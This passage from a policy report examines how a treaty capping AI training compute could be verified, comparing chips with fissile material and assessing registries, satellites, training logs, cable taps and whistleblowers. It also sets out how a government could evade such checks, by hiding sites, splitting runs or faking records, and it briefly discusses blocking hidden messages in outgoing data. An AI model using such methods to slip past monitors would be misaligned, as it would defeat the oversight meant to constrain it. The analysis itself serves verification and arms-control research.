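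A government could also build a smaller site. One with 1,600 chips would need only a little over 2 MW, but the training run would take about five years.

### Chips and fissile material

Most proposals focus on chips because the other ingredients of AI are harder to control. Algorithms and data are easy to copy, and electricity has many other uses. Chips are physical objects that only a few companies make, so people compare them to the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons.

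| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | About a dozen countries can enrich uranium | TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and only ASML makes the lithography machines they require |
| Amount needed for a violation | 8 kg of plutonium for one bomb | 32,000 chips, or about 500 tonnes of servers, for the 90-day run above |
| Peaceful uses | Reactor fuel, research, medicine | Almost any large business |
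| Traces of past use | Plutonium shows when someone last purified it | None, once the owner wipes the memory |
| Finished product | Every bomb needs more material | Anyone with the file can copy the model |
| Useful life | Thousands of years for plutonium | A few years before better chips replace them |

Chips are easier to control in some ways. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, so a few governments could watch the whole supply. A 45 MW data centre is also much harder to hide than 8 kg of metal.

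Peaceful uses complicate verification more for AI chips than for nuclear material. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) calls computing power much more dual-use than fissile material. Reactor fuel usually needs further enrichment in a special plant before it can be used in a bomb, but a chip that answers customers' questions one day can train a forbidden model the next. Inspectors therefore need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

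Late detection is much less useful for AI than for nuclear weapons because a trained model can be copied. Inspectors who find a secret enrichment plant after its first bomb can still prevent the second, but if they find a data centre after the training run has finished, the model may already be on a portable drive elsewhere.

Baker still concluded in 2023 that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those governments had managed in nuclear arms control. Nearly every country has disclosed where its civilian nuclear plants are, and the superpowers disclosed their missile bases, so disclosing data centres should be tolerable. Baker also roughly estimated that the direct cost of inspections would be no higher than what states accept for nuclear safeguards. However, these conclusions apply to training that uses thousands of specialised chips, and are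 little guide to training that uses a few hundred.

### What each method offers

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal system would prove that a country is following the rules while letting both sides keep their most important secrets. The available methods compromise between proof and secrecy in different ways.

| Method | What it can detect | What outsiders might learn | Status in late 2026 |
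|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and location checks | Chips that disappear or move | Who owns how many chips, and where | Incomplete private records; early location software |
| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared sites | Little from satellites; more from power records | In use |
| Visits to data centres | Missing, extra or rewired chips | The site's layout and security | Possible now |
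| Training logs that inspectors partly re-run | False claims about a run | Data, code and weights, unless the check happens on sealed computers | Research and small pilots |
| Monitoring hardware | Undeclared work on known chips | Potentially everything the chips process | Small pilots |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Any violation that enough people know about | Whatever the source passes on | Old methods, little tested on AI |

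*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ways to check compliance by how much help they require from the suspected country. Satellites require none, while a visit requires permission and monitoring hardware requires rules about the chips themselves.

### Registering and locating chips

A registry would give each chip an identity at the factory and record every sale and move. Koopmanschap and Barten think this could work for new chips, because governments could stop production at any factory that refused to cooperate.

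Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remainder, it attributes 1.1 million to China and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of these but leave around a million untraced. A million chips could carry out 31 of the 90-day runs at once. To rule out even one run, a registry would have to account for more than 99.8% of all the chips.

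A chip can also help show where it is. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds of the number being sent, the chip cannot be more than 200 kilometres from the server. Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in.

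A government could fool the check by extracting a chip's key and putting it in another machine, or by reporting the chip broken and continuing to use it. Inspectors would therefore have to see scrapped chips as well as working ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also discusses encrypted connections that could limit how many chips work together. Someone who stole 32,000 chips could not use them as a training cluster if the chips could not connect to one another.

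### Looking for large sites

Big data centres are identifiable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. About 10,000 H100s fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but they produce around 10 MW of heat and need rows of cooling towers that hardly any other building of that size has. One open-source program for detecting data centres in these images found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

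Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Satellite images would therefore probably reveal the 45 MW site in the example but not the one with 1,600 chips.

Electricity records have a similar limit. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to investigate one by one, but it has 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power day and night, so they could be mistaken for data centres. Inspectors would also depend on utilities in the suspected country, and a hostile government could order them to falsify their records.

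These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. A government could put its chips inside a steelworks, where their power use and heat would attract less attention, or underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the seabed as a hiding place, though it is unclear whether anyone could build there at the scale needed for frontier training. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be very difficult. Their 10 MW limit comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

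### Visiting data centres

Inspectors could start visiting data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as "currently deployable", but notes that they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a four-level scale for AI audits, whose highest level includes short-notice visits, cutting open sample chips and constant checks for deception. The scale's creators do not think this level is feasible yet.

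An inspector can count machines and trace cables but cannot see what the machines computed last month. An operator with an hour's warning could pause a forbidden run and start a harmless one. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors who live next to a data centre need less sophisticated equipment than those who visit twice a year.

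If the two sides can't agree on what a cluster is doing, they can switch it off and keep inspectors there to check that it stays off. This is crude and expensive, but it reveals almost nothing about anyone's models. It also gives the owner a good reason to accept a less drastic method.

### Training logs

Training leaves no natural trace on a chip, so Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed making chips and developers keep records. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) In outline, the scheme has five steps:

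1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps a record of every large run, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and collect their snapshots.
4. The developer shows which declared run produced each snapshot.
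5. Inspectors repeat parts of that run and check that they get the same weights.

If inspectors choose chips at random, they are likely to detect a large violation by checking only a small share of them. Suppose a country has a million declared chips and secretly uses 32,000 of them for a banned run, and each of those keeps a snapshot of the run. Inspectors who checked 71 chips at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 32,000. If the run needed only 3,600 chips, they would have to check about 640 for the same chance.

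Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the training to check a developer's records. If the developer had invented a tenth of them, re-running 30 randomly chosen segments would expose the fraud with a probability of 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. Repeating 1% of a 10^26 FLOP training run would take about 320 chips 90 days.

The re-run rarely produces exactly the same results, because chips round slightly differently when they add numbers in a different order. Inspectors have to allow for small differences, and a clever cheat might hide violations within that allowance. Baker and colleagues list detecting data and code designed to fool a partial re-run as an unsolved problem. A log also covers only the chips that keep one, so Shavit's scheme requires someone to track chips so that nobody can collect a large number without the recording software.

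The training records contain the developer's most valuable secrets, so a government would not want to hand them over. It could instead let inspectors repeat the training on sealed computers at the developer's site. The computers would output only an agreed answer, such as "the records match".

### Monitoring hardware

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

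Security features inside chips could provide the most complete record of what the chips do. But the United States would have to trust Huawei's chips to report accurately, and China would have to trust Nvidia's. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design from 2026, advises researchers not to count on such trust. Someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, and even an electron microscope can hardly detect the change. Nuclear specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states would both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

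The draft design mostly avoids the problem. A passive splitter, which contains no software and which both sides can take apart, copies the light travelling through a data centre's cables. A monitoring device turns the copied traffic into *hashes*, short codes that change if anyone alters the original data, and sends only these to the inspectors, so the data itself stays in the building. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the developer must feed the matching data into a sealed on-site computer, which checks it against the rules.

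To cheat, a government would have to tamper with the monitoring devices, find a cable without a splitter, or carry a model out by hand. The draft therefore also relies on cameras and guards. It does not cover hidden data centres, and neither does *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a related paper about recording everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world.

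A hash that doesn't match could also have an innocent explanation, such as a software bug or a stray particle that flipped a bit in memory. The treaty would soon collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, but excusing them all would let cheats blame the equipment. The two sides need to learn from tests which errors are normal, and agree in advance on how to investigate any that aren't.

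### The first field tests

Some of this equipment now exists in small numbers. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's own pilot, which uses network taps and repeated calculations to check work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Such equipment might verify, for example, that a cluster is only running models and not training them.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a second project in more detail. The start-up is fitting monitoring devices to two servers with 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The institute will plan its own attacks on the system without showing Lucid Computing the plan beforehand, and will publish the results even if the attacks succeed. This independence is probably the project's best feature, because people who build a security system are poor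 judges of how easily others could break it.

Lucid Computing says this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips. One target is to estimate computation from power use to within 10%. At a site with 100,000 chips, an error of that size could hide the work of 10,000 chips, enough to complete the 10^26 FLOP run in under ten months. A treaty would need more precise sensors, or taps and logs to compensate for imprecise ones.

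### Whistleblowers

People can report violations that no instrument would detect. This method is simple and has precedents, including the defectors who exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Baker and colleagues say its effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 500 people knew and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 99%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. In practice the chances are not independent. A government can choose staff for their loyalty, watch them and threaten their families, so the real figures might be much lower. A small site is harder to find by satellite, and because it needs fewer people, it is also less likely to be reported.

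A treaty could limit what whistleblowers reveal by having them report to a small international office, and only about violations. Governments would still worry that rivals would use the office to recruit spies.

### Combining the methods

Several weak verification methods can add up to a strong one. If six methods each had an independent 40% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 1 − 0.6^6, or about 95%. That might deter even a government that believed the winner of an AI race would take all.

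Hiding a site defeats several methods at once. If inspectors don't know about a building, they can't visit it, collect its logs or tap its cables. If only satellites, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are left, and each still has a 40% chance of detecting the site, the combined chance falls to 78%. That would no longer deter such a government, though it might deter one that stood to lose more from exposure.

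Governments might reasonably disagree about whether 78% is enough. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics, so that its conclusions would hold even if cooperation proved difficult. That is a sensible way to design a verification system, but, as with nuclear treaties, no agreement will offer complete certainty.

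### When training gets cheaper

A compute cap has a problem that a limit on plutonium does not. The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from year to year, but developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. Suppose training becomes three times more efficient every year, about the rate that MIRI's researchers assume. The run that needs 10^26 FLOP today then becomes much easier to hide:

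| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same ability | Chips for a 90-day run | Power | Time needed with 1,600 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 | 15 MW | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 5 MW | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 1.7 MW | 2 months |

After about 16 months, the power needed for the 90-day run drops below 10 MW, the level at which satellites start to miss sites. A government willing to accept a longer run could start the original one today at a 10 MW site and finish in a little over 13 months.

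The five-year figure for the small site is also too reassuring. If its owner waited about a year and a half for methods to improve, training would then take 11 months, and the model would be ready in about two and a half years.

Lawmakers could lower the cap each year to keep up, but a lower cap is harder to check. A developer could break MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP by running about 320 chips for 90 days on less than half a megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the limit falls, the search for hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail. Checks at declared sites should be less likely to fail, because each chip there is already monitored.

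An agreement could also slow gains in algorithmic efficiency. Researchers need a lot of computation to test new methods, so limits on large experiments would hold back later improvements. If efficiency rose by half each year instead of tripling, the 90-day run would still need about 14,300 chips and 20 MW after two years. Direct bans on research would slow progress further. But stopping people from thinking of a better algorithm is much harder than stopping them from buying 32,000 chips, and a government that found such an algorithm could keep it secret.

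### Small and scattered sites

A government could divide a training run between several buildings. Twenty sites with 1,600 chips each would have as much computing power as the 32,000-chip cluster, and each would draw just over 2 MW. Developers already have methods for training one model on distant computers that exchange much less data than usual. These methods lose some efficiency, so the run would need more chips or more time.

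Splitting a training run across many sites makes each site harder to detect but gives inspectors more chances to find one. If each of 20 sites had an independent 5% chance of being discovered during the project, inspectors would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. They might also detect the chips, engineers and network links that the sites would need. But finding a small cluster would not prove that it was part of a larger run, and its owner could claim it was doing ordinary work.

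One answer is to make countries declare even clusters far too small for a forbidden run. MIRI's draft sets the threshold at 16 H100s. Failing to declare a cluster would then be a violation in itself, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove what it was for. But universities and thousands of ordinary companies would have to register their clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* expects governments with small secret data centres to want to use monitored ones too, because most of the computing power would be there, and this would give inspectors another chance to catch them.

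### Chips already sold

The best reply to the problem of missing chips is that governments would mostly have to solve it once. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if a treaty brought every new chip under supervision, nobody could add to the hidden stock. Governments would then have to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began. They could also give owners time to declare chips without punishment, or even buy the chips from them.

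Waiting for the hidden chips to wear out or become obsolete would not be enough without limits on algorithms. The chips would break down and fall behind new ones, but better training methods would make each working chip more useful. If each year training became three times as efficient and a tenth of the hidden chips failed, the remaining chips could do the equivalent of 2.7 times as much training as the year before.

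The number of chips to trace also grows every year, which is a reason to start a registry before anyone has agreed on a cap.

### Ability gained after training

Developers increasingly improve a model after its main training run. They have it attempt many problems, keep the successful attempts, and adjust the weights to make similar answers more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating answers, which looks much like serving customers. An operator who says a cluster only runs models might therefore also be using it to collect training examples.

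*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests several ways to stop this. Developers could be required to account for more than 95% of their computation, leaving less than 5% to produce such examples secretly. Inspectors could have the chips' memory wiped every few minutes, leaving too little time to copy out an improved model. They could also repeat the calculations behind outgoing data, to leave almost no room for hidden messages. The author guesses that any of these measures would hold for at least a year, unless AI greatly sped up the search for ways around them.

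MIRI's draft would allow at most 10^23 operations for further training of an existing model. At a site with 100,000 chips, even 5% of them, or 5,000 chips, could perform that many in about 14 hours. A hidden site could do the same in 90 days with only 32 chips. A limit on further training is therefore much harder to verify than a cap on new models.

Users can make a model more capable without changing its weights by giving it better tools or more computing time for each answer. Inspectors who looked only at training would miss these gains. They would have to retest the model with the latest tools, and perhaps limit how many chips could run it.

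### Open-weight models already released

Baker and colleagues designed most of their methods for violations that use thousands of chips over several months, but a small attack with an open-weight model needs only one server. An agreement could still limit large-scale use, since running hundreds of thousands of copies of a model at once takes a big data centre. That limit would help against a swarm of AI agents, but not against a single agent that helps a criminal break into a hospital.

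Released models also make cheating easier. A government with a secret site could download a good model and improve it instead of training one from scratch. Only the limit on further training would then constrain it, and that limit is the hardest to check.

Limits on future releases of open models are unusually easy to verify, because a developer cannot publish a model's weights in secret. If China and the United States agreed not to allow the release of open models above a certain level of ability, each would quickly find out if the other's companies released one, but only after the model was out.

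### How long preparation would take

Nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of how long it would take to build a system that rival governments could trust. Lucid Computing aims to go from separate devices to a complete system that outsiders have attacked within 18 months, but only on 16 chips. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* aims for equipment that technicians could install in weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and preferably less than 1%, but the design still needs testing. Adding new security features to the chips themselves would take years because manufacturers plan their products so far ahead.

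According to a review by Amodo that Lucid Computing cites, researchers have made good progress on the mathematics of repeating calculations, but they are behind schedule on securing the computers that repeat them, installing taps reliably and guarding the equipment.

Visits, interviews and whistleblower programmes need less preparation than technical methods, so governments could use them in a first agreement and add the technical methods as they became available. Baker similarly recommends an incomplete system with the legal powers to expand quickly when governments want it to. The strongest nuclear inspections all grew out of weaker ones. If governments waited until the technology was ready, inspectors would have no experience in data centres when they needed it.

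The United States and China could also test equipment together before they agreed on any limits. Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. A treaty that Washington and Moscow had signed in 1974 took effect in 1990. Some researchers in the United States and China are already working on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, has Chinese and Western authors and draws on earlier cooperation between governments. These researchers do not speak for Beijing or Washington, and neither government has publicly offered the other a data centre to practise on.

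Delay makes limits harder to verify because the same training run needs fewer chips and less power over time. If training efficiency triples every year, the 90-day run will need only about 6,200 chips and 9 MW by the end of an 18-month pilot, and satellites could easily miss it.
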